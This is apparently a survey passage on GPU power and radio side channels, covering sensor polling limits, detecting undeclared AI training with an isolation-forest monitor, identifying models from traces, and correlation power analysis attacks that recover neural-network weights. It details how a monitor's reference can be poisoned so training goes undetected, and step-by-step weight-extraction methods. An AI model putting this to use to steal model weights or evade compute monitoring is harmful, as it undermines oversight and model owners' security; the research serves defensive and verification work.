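
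The choice of reading also matters. Since 2023, nvidia-smi has offered an "instant" and an "average" reading. The H100 defaults to the average, which covers one second. On the A100, Yang and colleagues measured a 25-millisecond window with every driver version, although NVIDIA documented a one-second average for that GPU generation. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, the instant reading rose when only the CPU was busy, so an attacker using it to watch the GPU would also record the CPU's work.

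The built-in sensor measures the level of power more reliably than its timing. NVIDIA claimed it was accurate to within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found that the error grew with the load and was usually within 5%, or 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700. On any one card, the relationship between reported and actual power was almost perfectly linear, so comparisons between two workloads on the same card are sound. But the error differed from card to card, with no pattern by model or manufacturer, so someone who profiles one GPU and then attacks another may have to correct for a shift of several per cent.

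The newest GPUs in these tests were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and GH200. For Blackwell, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports the limits of NVIDIA's tools on a GB200, a package that combines Blackwell GPUs with a CPU. The monitoring mode of nvidia-smi collects data at most once a second, while DCGM, NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs in data centres, can collect it every 100 milliseconds. These are limits on how often the tools can poll, so they do not show whether the Blackwell sensor still samples only part of the run time.

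### Polling every 100 milliseconds

NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi describes a loop option that repeats a query at an interval the user chooses. Many researchers poll every 100 milliseconds. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 1,788 runs that fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further) and 405 runs that served them. It covers the L40S, A100, H100 and H200, with a separate trace for each GPU.

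The two halves of the dataset differ in time resolution, although Wang and colleagues polled at the same nominal rate throughout. They recorded the instant reading from nvidia-smi for fine-tuning, but for serving they used DCGM's standard power field, a smoothed average that flattens peaks shorter than a second. In one example they instead polled DCGM's instantaneous field every 20 milliseconds, and they plan to log that field in future releases. They warn that the dataset does not resolve changes faster than 100 milliseconds.

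Much of a workload's structure is slower than that. In the fine-tuning traces, power dropped to a plateau whenever the program saved a copy of the model, and the backward pass lasted longer and varied more than the forward pass. In the serving traces, short peaks during prefill alternated with longer, lower stretches during decode. Sparse or bursty traffic left the GPUs idle between requests, which widened the range of power draw from about 20 watts to about 1,100.

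Researchers measure work that lasts only milliseconds by repeating it. *Kareus* (2026), a system for saving energy in the training of large models, runs each piece of work repeatedly for five seconds to measure its energy use. It then lets the GPU cool for five seconds, since a warm chip draws more power.

Energy counters offer another way around the averaging. A counter adds up all the energy used since some starting point, and the difference between two readings gives the average power between them:

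$$\bar{P} = \frac{E(t_2) - E(t_1)}{t_2 - t_1}$$

The energy counter on AMD's MI250X refreshes every millisecond, and McDaniel and colleagues used it to recover changes in power that the GPU's own averaged reading had smoothed away. NVIDIA's GPUs also have an energy counter. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* uses it for its main measurements because NVML's power reading is averaged over one second, which is too long to resolve short stretches of decoding. It is unclear whether NVIDIA's counter includes the energy used during the gaps that Yang and colleagues found.

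Operators who only want to track energy use can measure far less often. For *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (2026), Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues monitored 52 servers with four H100s each for four weeks, reading the energy counters once a minute. Such a log would show when a GPU was busy and roughly how heavily it was loaded, but not the individual requests.

### Reading a GPU through a USB or HDMI port

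An attacker with physical access can sometimes monitor a GPU's power draw without opening the machine. Arefin and Serwadda (2024), in *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, built a small device that plugs into a port and draws a steady current of about half an ampere from its 5-volt pin through two 20-ohm resistors in parallel. When the GPU suddenly draws more power, the voltage of the shared supply shifts slightly before it settles, which changes the current through the resistors. A Hall sensor with a bandwidth of 20 kilohertz measured these changes, and a small microcontroller board sampled the sensor 40,000 times a second. The board's converter could have taken 350,000 samples a second, but the sensor's bandwidth would have made most of them redundant.

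The device was tested on a desktop computer with an RTX 2060 Super and a 450-watt power supply. The GPU ran image-recognition networks from ten families, and a classifier trained on earlier recordings identified the right family 94% of the time from recordings taken at the HDMI port. Accuracy fell to 76% for network variants that were not in its training data.

The USB results were less consistent. The best accuracy was 71% in the plain test and 99% when the classifier could also answer "unknown". An extra option normally makes a task harder, which is a reason to treat the 99% figure with caution.

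The study shows that a GPU's activity can leak into unrelated parts of a computer. It is weaker evidence about data centres, because everything in the test shared one modest power supply. A server with larger supplies and several GPUs would probably give a weaker and more mixed signal.

### Radio emissions from the same currents

A changing current creates a changing magnetic field, so changes in a GPU's current also produce radio emissions that an antenna can pick up. The antenna's signal is related to power draw but does not measure watts. It depends on how quickly the current changes, the antenna's distance and angle, and which wires radiate well at a given frequency. The signal does not directly show a steady draw, but it can include fast switching inside the chip that the board's capacitors smooth out before it reaches the power cable.

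Ji and colleagues encountered this difference when they used a GPU as a transmitter. Their program switched the load at 2 kilohertz to send a one and at 200 hertz to send a zero, and an antenna near the hardware picked up the emissions. The strength of the emissions followed no clear pattern, but the ratio of the energy in two frequency bands, around 700 kilohertz and 1.1 megahertz, let them read more than 99% of the bits correctly. Results from radio emissions, such as those Horvath and colleagues obtained from the Jetson board and the RTX 4090, therefore do not show that a power meter would have recovered the same secret.

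### Who can use each measuring point

Faster measurements generally need closer access. The table gives the rates reported in the sources above. The NVML row shows how often NVML returns a new value, rather than how often it is polled.

| Measuring point | What it covers | Usable rate | Access needed | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack PDU | All servers in the rack | About 1 reading a second | Operator's management network | Operator, or an inspector by agreement |
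| Server sensors, BMC or plug-in meter | One server, sometimes its main components | 1 to 10 readings a second; faster BMC polling may repeat values | Administrator rights, or access to the server's plug | Operator, host administrator, technician |
| USB or HDMI port | Voltage shifts on a shared supply, on a desktop | Changes up to 20 kHz | A free port on the outside of the machine | Cleaner, maintenance worker, technician |
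| Power cable and PCIe slot | One GPU card | 5,000 to 20,000 readings a second; a Rogowski coil responds up to 30 MHz | An open server | Technician, or an inspector by agreement |
| GPU's own sensor through NVML | One whole GPU, including all its MIG partitions | About 10 new values a second on the A100 and H100, 50 on the V100 | An ordinary user account | Another tenant, host administrator |
| Probe beside the chip | The chip or one of its regulators | Potentially megahertz, depending on the board's capacitors | An open server and an exposed circuit board | Laboratory, or a technician with time alone |
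| Antenna (radio, not power) | Mixed emissions from the chip and board | Potentially megahertz and above | Closeness, up to one metre in the RTX 4090 test | Technician, or a visitor who can leave equipment nearby |

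## Identifying the workload and the model from a trace

Whether a GPU is working is the easiest thing to tell from its power draw. An idle GPU draws a small part of its maximum power, so one reading a second is enough to show when work starts and stops. Telling training from inference is harder, because both consist mostly of the same matrix multiplications and either can push a GPU close to its power limit.

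### Training, inference or idle

The optimiser update is the easiest part of training to recognise, and inference lacks it. Gargiulo and Kulp expected memory speed to limit the update, leaving the arithmetic units waiting for data. In their recordings of an H200, the current generally dipped briefly when a model updated its weights. Almost all the variation in the current during AI work was below 20 kilohertz, and the phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz.

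They reduced each five-second recording to 30 numbers, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and how regularly the signal repeated. None of these depended on the absolute size of the current. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, first separated AI work from everything else, including idling, and then separated training from inference. The forest scored 97% on models missing from its training data, while always answering "training" would have scored 55%, the share of recordings that were of training. The inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, but a real server also spends much of its time generating replies.

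Much slower readings also carry this information. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine NVML readings once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Kimpson puts their accuracy at 98% across nine types of GPU. Because they used all nine readings, the figure does not show how accurate power readings alone would be.

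### Checking a GPU against its declared work

A classifier of this kind needs labelled examples of training, and it may fail on a kind of training that nobody recorded. Kimpson tested a method for inspectors that records only the work an operator has declared and flags whatever looks different. The recordings came from a Rogowski coil on the auxiliary supply cable of one H200 NVL, sampled 199,808 times a second. Over 62 runs and 23.4 hours, the GPU generated replies, processed prompts, trained models, ran non-AI programs or sat idle. Kimpson summarised each five-second window of almost a million readings with 25 features.

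The detector is an isolation forest. Each of its 500 trees picks a feature at random, splits the windows at a random value of that feature, and repeats this on each part. A window that differs from the rest ends up alone after only a few splits. The standard score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-h(x)/c}$$

where $h(x)$ is the average number of splits it takes to isolate window $x$, and $c$ is the number that an ordinary window would take. An ordinary window therefore scores 0.5, and a more unusual one scores higher. The forest learned only from declared work, namely reply generation, prompt processing and idling. Kimpson then took separate recordings of declared work and set the threshold at the score that 95% of their windows stayed below. It came to 0.629, which a window exceeds if the trees isolate it in less than about two-thirds of the usual number of splits.

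This check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. On a held-out test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of reply-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows. The detection rates for disguised training are weaker evidence than the test-day results because they come from recordings that Kimpson used for development. Those recordings also lacked the disguise that had worked best against earlier detectors.

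For the test day, the check ran continuously as a monitor, starting a new window every second and raising an alarm when it had flagged three of five successive windows. That day's recordings of declared inference contained 192 episodes of training, between 5.1 seconds and four minutes long. Four were cut short by the end of a recording, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 of these, an alarm was already active when the episode began. They counted as detected because the monitor had rarely flagged the stretches between episodes. For the other 141, the median delay was 3.0 seconds, about the minimum for a rule that needs three flagged windows.

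The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none during reply generation, which lasted only 28 minutes, so the true rate on a busy server could be as high as six false alarms an hour. The test day included no declared prompt processing.

An alarm shows only that the GPU is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work.

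### How a bad reference blinds the monitor

The method depends on the reference, meaning the recordings of declared work that train the forest and set the threshold. An inspector would easily notice some faults in the reference. For example, when Kimpson included only reply generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle.

Other faults produce no warning. In one test, the recordings used to set the threshold included idle ones that the forest had not been trained on. These scored high and raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and stayed quiet on declared work, as a healthy monitor would. An inspector could find this fault by deliberately running some training, because this monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training.

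That precaution can fail if the operator trains a model while the inspector records the reference. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows that set the threshold. The threshold is set so that 5% of the windows score above it, and 18 is 5% of 358, so the threshold rose into the range of the training scores. The monitor then detected none of the disguised run that most resembled declared work. It still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training would not have revealed the problem. Including training runs in the recordings that the forest learns from did similar damage. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor flagged none of a separate fine-tuning run.

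A reference can become less reliable over time, even if it was made honestly. In a smaller test, a reference built from about four minutes of reply generation on one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the run it came from. The main reference, which covered several days, was much steadier.

Moving a detector from one set-up to another is even harder. Kimpson trained two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on their published recordings and applied them to the new recordings, made with the same model of GPU and the same type of probe. The version trained on examples of disguised training flagged every window of prompt processing as training. The version trained without those examples flagged only 2.4% of them, but it missed one disguised run entirely. The reproduced classifier reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings instead of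 97%, and the two sets of recordings differed in filtering and sampling rate, but an eavesdropper who profiles one GPU and attacks another faces the same difficulty.

### What a server's power shows about its requests

On a GPU that serves a model, the next level of detail is when requests arrive and how long they last. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, measured this to help engineers plan the electricity supply of data centres. They polled nvidia-smi every 250 milliseconds on Azure servers with eight A100s or eight H100s.

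In one recording, an H100 ran Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights, while requests arrived about every four seconds. Power rose sharply when a request arrived and the GPU processed its prompt (prefill), settled on a plateau while the GPU generated the reply (decode), and dropped when the request finished. Each step in the trace lined up with a change in the number of active requests. Wilkins and colleagues give typical levels of 80–90% of rated power for prefill and 40–60% for decode, which would be 560–630 watts and 280–420 watts on a 700-watt H100.

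Wilkins and colleagues predicted power from requests. They did not try to recover requests from a power trace, as an eavesdropper would. Their neural network received only the number of active requests at each moment and the latest change in that number, and predicted which of 8 to 12 typical power levels the GPU was at. For models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, the resulting artificial traces matched the total energy of real ones to within 5% in most configurations, but individual readings were often off by about a third of the power range.

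The same relationship suggests how someone might attempt it. They model the time that a request occupies the GPU as

$$T = T_{\text{prefill}}(n_{\text{in}}) + n_{\text{out}} \times T_{\text{token}}$$

Here $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number in the reply, and $T_{\text{token}}$ is the time for each new token. If an observer has profiled the same model and knows that a token takes 10 milliseconds, a five-second plateau suggests a reply of about 500 tokens. Polling every 250 milliseconds makes each end of the plateau uncertain by up to 25 tokens.

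Timing individual requests from a power trace works best on a quiet server. When requests overlap, a drop in power shows that one of them has finished but not which one. If two requests start at 0 and 2 seconds, and the power drops at 10 and 12 seconds, they may have lasted ten seconds each, or twelve and eight. At high load, the power stays near its ceiling and dips only when the queue empties, so individual requests can't be distinguished in the trace.

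MoE models fit the pattern less well. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the artificial traces were off by about 11% in total energy and reproduced much less of how power varies over time. Wilkins and colleagues attribute the difference to the router, which chooses experts based on the data, so its choices do not show up in a count of requests. If so, the part of the power trace that their model cannot explain contains some information about what the requests contain.

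Summing the power of many servers hides individual requests. In a simulated hall of 240 servers, the ratio of the power's standard deviation to its mean fell from 0.58 for one server to 0.13 for the site, and most of the remaining variation followed the daily cycle of demand. Training may be easier to detect at that scale because its steps repeat. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tracks the slowly drifting frequency of those steps, but only in modelled traces.

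### Naming a model from a short list

A model's architecture affects power because a larger model does more work per token. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, began with small translation models on a laptop GPU. These models have an encoder, which reads the whole input sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation word by word. In the power readings, the encoder appeared as a low step of about 6 watts. The decoder's power then rose in steps to about 20 watts, with more steps for models with more layers.

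They attributed the staircase to the growing amount of text the decoder has to process for each new word. A server with a KV cache avoids most of that repeated work, so the steps may be flatter there. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, drew a steady 27.5 watts on the same GPU, and its individual layers were not visible at this sampling rate.

The main experiment used an A40, a data-centre GPU with a 300-watt limit. Chaudhuri and colleagues ran each model repeatedly for 120 seconds and read the power and temperature through nvidia-smi about seven times a second, for about 840 readings of each. They collected 100 such traces per model, always starting with the GPU at 28°C. They used 80% of the traces to train a small neural network and the rest to test it.

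The study used eight published language models and eight vision models, each group drawn from four families. The network first had to identify a model's family. Separate networks then distinguished models within a family by their number of layers or attention heads (the parallel units that compare tokens within a layer). The often-quoted accuracies of 95.00% for language and 91.25% for vision are the best of five rounds of testing. The table compares the average accuracies with the score from always giving the most common answer.

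| Task | Possible answers | Always the commonest answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family of a language model | 4 families, 8 models | 50% | 89% |
| Family of a vision model | 4 families, 8 models | 37.5% | 84.75% |
| Attention heads, T5 language models | 8, 12, 16 or 32 | 25% | 100% |
| Layers, Meta language models | 12 or 24 | 50% | 100% |
| Attention heads, Meta vision models | 3, 6 or 12 | 33% | 100% |
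| Attention heads, Google vision models | 12 or 16 | 50% | 100% |
| Attention heads, Microsoft vision models | 3 or 12 | 50% | 100% |

The 100% results are much less impressive when read alongside the second column. The four models in the T5 family each have a different number of attention heads, and the largest has 3 billion weights. The network could get every answer right from how hard the GPU was working, even if the trace contained no sign of the heads themselves. The test traces came from the same models as the training traces, so the results do not show that the network could identify the number of heads in an unfamiliar model.

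Chaudhuri and colleagues also trained nine models of their own, with different numbers of layers and heads, and identified them with 96% to 100% accuracy. These models, too, were in both the classifier's training data and its test data, whereas Arefin and Serwadda's HDMI-port classifier lost accuracy when tested on variants that were not in its training data.

The network could also only choose among the four families, so it would have assigned a model from a fifth family to one of them. Someone spying on a real provider would need to profile every plausible model on the same type of GPU, with similar software and batch sizes. Fine-tuned versions of one model would be even harder to tell apart, because they share an architecture and differ only in their weights. Energon is therefore good evidence that an attacker can use slow software readings to distinguish known models of clearly different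 sizes, but weak evidence that such readings can reveal an unknown architecture.

### Was the attacker really in another virtual machine?

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe an attacker who rents one virtual machine and watches a model in another on the same GPU. They argue that the power and temperature readings come from sensors on the physical card, which virtualisation cannot divide. Their reported experiments do not include this arrangement, so they do not show that readings can cross from one virtual machine to another. The researchers ran the target model on an A40 alongside other processes, such as large matrix multiplications or image classification, and recorded the card's readings.

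Other work on the card does not necessarily hide the signal. With one matrix multiplication running in the background, average accuracy in identifying the model family stayed at about 89%. Accuracy within families dropped from 100% to 92% for Meta's models and 87% for T5, and running three or four processes at once lowered the figures only a little.

The A100 test by Fu and colleagues is still the closest demonstration of reading across a boundary, but it used a container instead of a virtual machine. A container shares the host's operating system, whereas a virtual machine has its own, and the operator decides which readings it receives. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA replied that operators should disable such readings for sensitive uses.

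Chaudhuri and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments to test how useful a leaked architecture is. In the first, they built a copy of a translation model with the right number of layers and heads, and its translations scored 93.5 out of 100 on a measure of similarity. In the second, they altered images to fool copies of two vision models, and the same images fooled the originals about 94% of the time on average. They reported no comparison with copies that had the wrong architecture, so it is unclear how much the leak contributed.

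### Reconstructing an unknown architecture from radio emissions

An attacker without a list of candidates has to identify the layers from the trace one at a time. This is possible in principle because the GPU must finish one step of a network before it starts the next. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) showed this by measuring a GPU's magnetic field with an induction sensor. The signal dropped sharply whenever the GPU synchronised between two steps, and the length and shape of the signal between drops reflected the layer. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separated the layers of an image-recognition network using the GPU's performance counters, which count events such as instructions and memory reads. That work aimed to detect tampering and did not measure power.

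Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, present the most ambitious version of this attack, which they call ModelSpy. It uses radio emissions instead of power. A GPU's memory clocks and voltage regulators constantly emit radio signals, and the GPU's memory traffic makes those signals stronger or weaker. In simplified form,

$$s_{\text{EM}}(t) = s_{\text{carrier}}(t) \cdot s_{\text{DNN}}(t)$$

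where $s_{\text{carrier}}$ is the steady emission and $s_{\text{DNN}}$ follows the network's activity, mainly its reads and writes to memory. Layers differ in how much data they move, so the strength of the signal steps up and down as the GPU passes from one layer to the next. Xiao and colleagues recorded it with an antenna tuned to 5 gigahertz, just outside the band that Wi-Fi uses, at 8 million samples a second.

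Unlike Energon's software, the neural network that Xiao and colleagues trained labels the layers along a recording and estimates each one's settings, such as the size of its filters. To train it, they generated random network designs and ran them. To avoid collecting huge numbers of radio recordings, they trained it first on logs of memory activity from inside the GPU, which are cleaner and easier to gather, and then on a smaller set of radio signals. Popular Science reports that the first stage raised accuracy in identifying layers from 92.5% to 97.6%.

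Such an attack must identify one sequence of layers among about 10⁷⁰ if each layer in a 100-layer network can be one of five types. That takes about 232 yes-or-no answers, compared with three for choosing among eight models. Real networks are far more regular, since a transformer repeats the same block many times. The attack is still much harder than naming a known model, and success shows that the trace reveals more about the model.

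Across 141,000 runs on five GPUs, Xiao and colleagues report 97.6% accuracy in identifying layers and 94.0% in identifying their settings. The 97.6% is the share of the recording to which the software assigned the right layer, not the share of networks it identified without error. If the software got each layer's settings right 94% of the time, and mistakes were independent, it would reconstruct a 12-layer network without error about 48% of the time. An attacker who wants a similar model for testing attacks may not need an exact copy, though, and Xiao and colleagues found that their reconstructions performed comparably to the originals.

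Accuracy fell with distance. According to Popular Science, the attack still identified layers with 86.7% accuracy and settings with 81.7% accuracy when the antenna was five metres from an RTX 3060 Ti, and accuracy for layers stayed near 96% through glass, wood or concrete. The equipment fitted in a 20-litre backpack. The attack did not recover any weights.

All five GPUs were consumer cards, from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 4060 Ti. In a data centre rack, many GPUs emit radio signals at the same time, often while working on parts of the same model, and each may be processing a batch from many users. Xiao and colleagues' results therefore provide little evidence about whether the attack would work on an H100 in service. Like other results from radio emissions, they also do not show that a power meter could do the same.

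## Recovering model weights

An attacker who knows a model's architecture still needs its weights to copy the model. Weights are well suited to statistical analysis because they stay the same from one run to the next, so an attacker can record the GPU's power draw millions of times while it uses the same weight. An attacker who can submit inputs also knows what each weight in the first layer is multiplied by. The inputs to deeper layers are the results of earlier layers, so the attacker has to recover those earlier layers first.

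### Correlation power analysis step by step

Correlation power analysis (CPA), which exploits operand leakage, has four steps:

1. Record a trace for each of many known inputs while the chip multiplies them by the same secret weight.
2. Guess the weight, and calculate the result that the chip would have produced for each input if the guess were right.
3. Turn each result into a predicted power level, usually its Hamming weight (its number of ones) or its Hamming distance from the value it replaces.
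4. Calculate how well the predictions correlate with the measurements, repeat this for every possible weight, and keep the guess with the highest correlation.

The correlation for one guess is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(t_i - \bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2 \, \sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

where $h_i$ is the predicted level for input $i$, $t_i$ is the measured one, and $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{t}$ are their averages. It is 1 if the measurements rise exactly in line with the predictions and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. The attacker doesn't need to know how many watts one bit costs, because the formula ignores the scale.

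Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the attacker submits five inputs. The readings below are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Input | Reading | Ones in the product if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 49 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 55 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 53 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 57 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.95** | **0.19** | **0.71** |

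For a guess of 3, the numerator is 12 and the two sums in the denominator are 4 and 40, so the correlation is 12/√160, or 0.95. The guess of 7 is wrong but still gives 0.71, because five readings are too few to rule it out. A guess of 6 would give the same correlation as 3 no matter how many readings the attacker took, because doubling a whole number shifts its binary digits without changing how many are ones. Attackers therefore often guess the first two weights together and predict the sum of their products.

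### How many traces an attack needs

A correlation calculated from $n$ traces differs from the true one by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the true correlation is small. If the right guess has a true correlation of $\rho$ and a wrong guess has zero, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. For the right guess to win 99.99% of the time, $\rho$ must be 3.72 times as large as that, which gives

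$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 3.72^2}{\rho^2} \approx \frac{28}{\rho^2}$$

A correlation of 0.1 therefore takes about 2,800 traces, and a correlation of 0.01 takes about 280,000. These counts are for telling the right guess from a single wrong one. With 35,000 candidates, three or four wrong guesses would still beat the right one on average. Making the right guess beat all of them with the same confidence takes about two and a half times as many traces, and ruling out wrong guesses that resemble the right one takes even more.

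Correlations vary widely between set-ups. *Guess My Weight* (2026) reports absolute correlations of 0.74 to 0.93 between measured power and the Hamming weight of a single 32-bit product, so an attack would need only a few dozen traces. The earlier estimate for one register on an A100, an SNR of 1 in 41,000, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.005, at which an attack would need more than a million traces.

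### BarraCUDA: weights from small GPU boards

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) reported what they believed was the first recovery of a neural network's weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They measured radio emissions, rather than power, from the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, small NVIDIA boards for cameras and robots.

Their target was EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network for recognising images. Such a network slides filters, small grids of weights, over an image and adds up the products at each position. The GPU computes this sum in stages:

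$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

Once the attacker knows the sum so far, $s_{j-1}$, and the input $x_j$, only the weight $w_j$ is unknown. CPA can therefore recover the weights one after another.

Horvath and colleagues removed the boards' heatsinks, cooled the chips with a fan and placed a small probe among the capacitors beside each chip. They took 10 billion readings a second and needed at least 5 billion a second to see any leakage. The attack also required knowing the network's architecture and having a second, identical board. On that board, they changed one weight at a time to find the moment in the trace when the GPU used it.

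On the Jetson Nano, the researchers report recovering 9,564 parameters in 16-bit floating-point format from the first two layers. They recorded up to 20 million traces in ten days. The analysis then took about six minutes per weight, or 40 days for all of them on one GPU, although many GPUs could share the work. On the Orin Nano, they recovered 316 weights in 8-bit integer format from the first layer.

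### Tensor cores, with a probe over the chip

BarraCUDA attacked a GPU's general-purpose cores, but large AI models do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores. In *Kraken*, published in March 2026, Horvath and colleagues attacked the tensor cores of a Jetson Orin Nano. They photographed the chip in infrared light, which passes through silicon, to find the blocks that contain the tensor cores and their registers. They placed the probe over or next to one of these blocks and took 20 billion readings a second.

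The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first of the network's two layers. The weights were 8-bit integers, and each result that the GPU wrote to a register combined four of them. Guessing all four together would have meant testing 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion, so the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero, which left 256 candidates for the remaining weight.

| | BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | BarraCUDA, Orin Nano | Kraken, Orin Nano |
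|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits attacked | General-purpose cores | General-purpose cores | Tensor cores |
| Clock speed | 920 MHz | 625 MHz | 920 MHz |
| Readings per second | 10 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion |
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 8-bit integer |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 | 288 |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |

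*Kraken* reports both averages in the last cell, in consecutive sentences. Horvath and colleagues contrast their result with the millions of traces BarraCUDA needed, but BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights on the same type of board was also 300,000 traces. The improvement is therefore probably threefold at most, although the newer attack was carried out against a faster clock and more parallel circuits.

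The 2026 work added the method of summing predicted bit flips across a warp. It also combined several points in a trace where the GPU used the same weight. With three such points, the correct value of one weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

Both attacks measured radio emissions near the chip, not board power. A probe over one block picks up mainly that block's activity, while a meter on the supply cable measures the total power drawn by the whole board.

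### Reading weights from a metre away

Horvath and colleagues also tested whether weights leak at a greater distance from the chip. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta language model with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090 and placed an antenna a metre away behind glass. They tuned a radio receiver to the card's clock frequency and did not open or modify the card.

The researchers tested the attack on one weight in each of three matrices of the first layer. In the calculation they targeted, the GPU adds up eight products before storing the result. They assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights and looked for the last among 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. Random guessing would have ranked it around 2,550th on average, so the emissions contained information about the weights,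 but the attack identified only one of the three.

The researchers estimate that without the seven known weights, an attacker would have to test up to 2⁴⁴ combinations (about 18 trillion) for each weight while holding the other seven inputs fixed. A language model gives an attacker little control over those inputs, because it turns each token into a fixed list of numbers. The researchers call the attack a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

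### From one layer to a whole model

Horvath and colleagues expected BarraCUDA to need no more traces for deeper layers than for the first two. Three of the researchers behind both attacks later worked on a simulation that contradicts this. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who tries to recover complete image-recognition networks from noise-free readings of Hamming weights or distances.

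The number of traces needed grew roughly exponentially with depth. In an 11-layer network, approximate recovery took 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. One cause is that CPA needs varied inputs to distinguish candidate weights, but the inputs to deeper layers vary less, and many of them are zero.

Rounding is the other cause of errors in the recovered weights. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring numbers in the 16-bit floating-point format are about 0.008 apart. If the running sum is 10 and the next product is 0.003, the new sum rounds back to 10, and the trace contains no information about that weight. More often, two neighbouring candidates for a weight round to the same sum, so the attacker can't tell them apart. In a simulated attack on an eight-layer network, some weights were still wrong after 150,000 noise-free traces. The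 same kind of attack recovered a full AES encryption key with fewer than ten traces.

BarraCUDA avoided some of these problems because its weights were random, not trained. Qaiss and colleagues found that when they drew weights at random from the range that BarraCUDA used, the numbers grew too large for the 16-bit format by the fourth layer, and recovery failed completely in the deeper layers. Recovery worked much further into a trained network, especially when the inputs were real images instead of random ones.

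However, an attacker may not need the exact weights. With 5,000 noise-free traces, a copy of the eight-layer network classified images as accurately as the original, despite errors in its weights. Matching the 11-layer network took 20,000 traces. For a 21-layer network with about 11 million weights, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the attempt cost over $5,000 in computing. A partial result can still be useful, because an attacker can keep the recovered layers and train the rest with less data.

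A small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed about a hundredfold, and at realistic noise levels, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million. The simulation did not combine several uses of a weight as *Kraken* did, so a real attack might need fewer traces. But the simulation also left out physical problems, such as finding the right moment in each trace.

### A data-centre GPU with a frontier model

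These attacks are good evidence that GPUs leak individual weights, but weak evidence that anyone could copy a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) from a data-centre GPU.

The largest models have up to trillions of weights. At BarraCUDA's six minutes per weight, analysing a trillion would take one GPU about 11 million years. If better software cut the time per weight to a millisecond, a thousand GPUs could finish in 12 days, but the attacker would still need usable traces from every layer.

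Parallel computation makes those traces much harder to get. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) built a small multiplier array on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and measured the chip's total power with a shunt resistor. With one arithmetic unit running, about 20,000 traces were enough to find two 8-bit weights. They then added units that multiplied the same input by different weights. In a noise-free simulation, the attack failed at about 15 parallel units, and on the real chip it failed at about eight, even with 100,000 traces.

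Collecting more power traces may not be enough to isolate individual multiplications, because units that share an input also tend to draw more or less power together, so their contribution does not average out like independent noise. An H100 at its peak speed in 16-bit formats performs about 275,000 multiplications per clock cycle, assuming a clock of 1.8 gigahertz. An attacker would therefore need a probe close enough to single out a few of them. Horvath and colleagues suggested in *BarraCUDA* that an attacker on a large GPU might need several probes, one for each active processor block. A data-centre GPU has more than a hundred such blocks, and a frontier model runs on many GPUs at once.

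Removing the cooler to place a probe close to the chip could overheat the GPU or shut it down. When Horvath and colleagues reported BarraCUDA to NVIDIA, it advised users to prevent physical access, which is little help to a cloud customer worried about the operator.

Batching can help an attacker who knows all the inputs in a batch, because each trace then gives more information about the weights. On a busy server, though, most of the inputs come from other users, which can make the attack harder. In BarraCUDA's test on the Orin Nano, raising the batch size from 1 to 16 increased the number of traces needed from about 300,000 to 500,000. The increase was modest partly because a small GPU can run only a few threads at once, and larger GPUs may behave differently.

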